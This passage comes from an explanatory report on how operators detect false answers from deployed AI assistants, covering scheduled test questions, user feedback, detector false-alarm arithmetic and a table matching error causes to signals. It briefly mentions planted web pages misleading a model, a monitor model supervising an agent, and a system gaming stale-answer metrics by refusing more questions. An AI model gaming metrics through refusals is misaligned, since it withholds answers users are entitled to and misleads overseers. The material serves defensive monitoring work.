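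Checking answers also costs money. Semantic entropy requires ten answers where the user needs one, and the method that diagnoses the disagreement adds at most two more model calls. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor called its second model an average of 6.4 times per run just to supervise the agent's 11 steps. Most operators will probably have to run cheap checks in code on every answer and expensive checks on only a sample.

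### Scheduled questions with known answers

An operator can write down the correct answers to a few questions and send those questions through the live system on a schedule. For example, a shop could ask its system every morning how long customers have to return a sale item and compare the reply with the rule in its policy database.

The correct answers should change from time to time. If an answer never changes, the model may know it from training, and a correct reply would not show that the search works. The shop could ask for the current delivery charge, or for the status of a test order that its staff update. If the assistant gives an outdated status for the order, the operator has found a silent fault that a groundedness check would miss.

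Marking the answers automatically is difficult. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) counts an answer as stale if it contains the old value and not the current one, and acknowledges several weaknesses in this test. At the shop, the test would miss the stale answer "You have a month", which does not contain "30 days". It would flag the correct answer "Sale items no longer get 30 days, only two weeks". An answer that mentions both periods would always pass, even if it applied the wrong one to sale items. A system can also lower its rate of stale answers by refusing more questions, so the operator has to count refusals separately.

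Scheduled questions can only find faults that somebody thought to test. They also tend to be clearer than real ones, so they may miss frame collapse. The shop could ask "How long do I have to return my jacket?" from a test account that had bought one in the sale. It could also add a question after each confirmed error. *Measuring Agents in Production* describes a similar practice in several industries, where teams start with a set of questions and expert answers and expand it using real conversations. Still, 15 of the 20 teams in the case studies had no such set and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions.

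### What users notice

Users sometimes know things that the operator's records don't show, such as what they meant by a question. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) found in interviews that 17 of 19 people who work on language model products collected user feedback, often through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. One of them, who worked on legal research, said that "binary feedback is not particularly useful" because it doesn't show what went wrong.

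Some teams give dissatisfied users a menu of likely reasons. Options such as "out of date", "wrong about my account" and "not what I asked" can point to different causes. The user may choose the wrong one, but the operator can compare the choice with the trace.

The larger problem is that most misled users have no reason to complain. An investor in the Regular plan who receives the Direct plan's return sees a plausible number. Moffatt discovered the error only when Air Canada refused the refund. Participants in NIST's workshops said that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. A practitioner interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* recalled tests in which engineers saw a bug but the user was delighted with the result. The number of complaints is therefore a poor estimate of the number of false answers.

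### How many alarms are right?

When false answers are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers, 2% of them false. A detector catches 80% of the false answers and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones. It flags 160 of the 200 false answers and 490 of the 9,800 correct ones, so

share of flags that are right = 160 / (160 + 490) ≈ 25%

The detector misses the other 40 false answers. It is still useful for choosing what to review, because 650 answers picked at random would include only about 13 false ones. But blocking every flagged answer would withhold about three correct answers for each false one. For half the flagged answers to be false, the detector could flag only about 1.6% of correct answers.

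Laboratory tests can make a detector look better than this because the answers they use often contain more errors. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) monitored solutions to mathematical problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of them correctly and an older Mistral model solved 26%. At the example's catch rate and false-alarm rate, 64% of the flags would be correct for Claude and 98% for Mistral. The paper also shows how to set an alarm threshold to keep false alarms within a chosen limit. The method requires examples already marked right or wrong, and the limit may not hold if customers start asking different questions.

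The overall catch rate can also hide a cause that the detector usually misses. If 150 of the 200 false answers were hallucinations and 50 came from outdated pages, the detector could reach 80% by catching every hallucination and only 10 of the errors from outdated pages. An operator can check for this by planting outdated pages and bad payloads in a test copy of the system and measuring the catch rate for each.

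### Matching signals to causes

The studies do not test every signal on every cause, so the ratings below are partly based on judgement. The ratings assume the operator keeps full traces, including document versions, and gives the AI judge the evidence the model received.

| Cause | Repeated answers | Groundedness check | AI judge | Trace | Scheduled questions | User reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
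| Hallucination | Often | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Falsehood learned in training (nothing reliable) | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Old knowledge used without a search | Rarely | Often | Sometimes | Often | Often | Sometimes |
| Outdated page | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Often | Sometimes |
| Planted page (nothing reliable) | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely |
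| Unusable payload marked as a success | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often | Often | Often | Sometimes |
| Plausible but wrong payload (nothing reliable) | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Unstated reading of an ambiguous question (nothing reliable) | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely |

For the four causes without a reliable signal, an operator can have people check a random sample of answers, using the trace and an independent source. This is slow when errors are rare. If one answer in 1,000 contains such an error, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none, and the operator must review about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of finding at least one.
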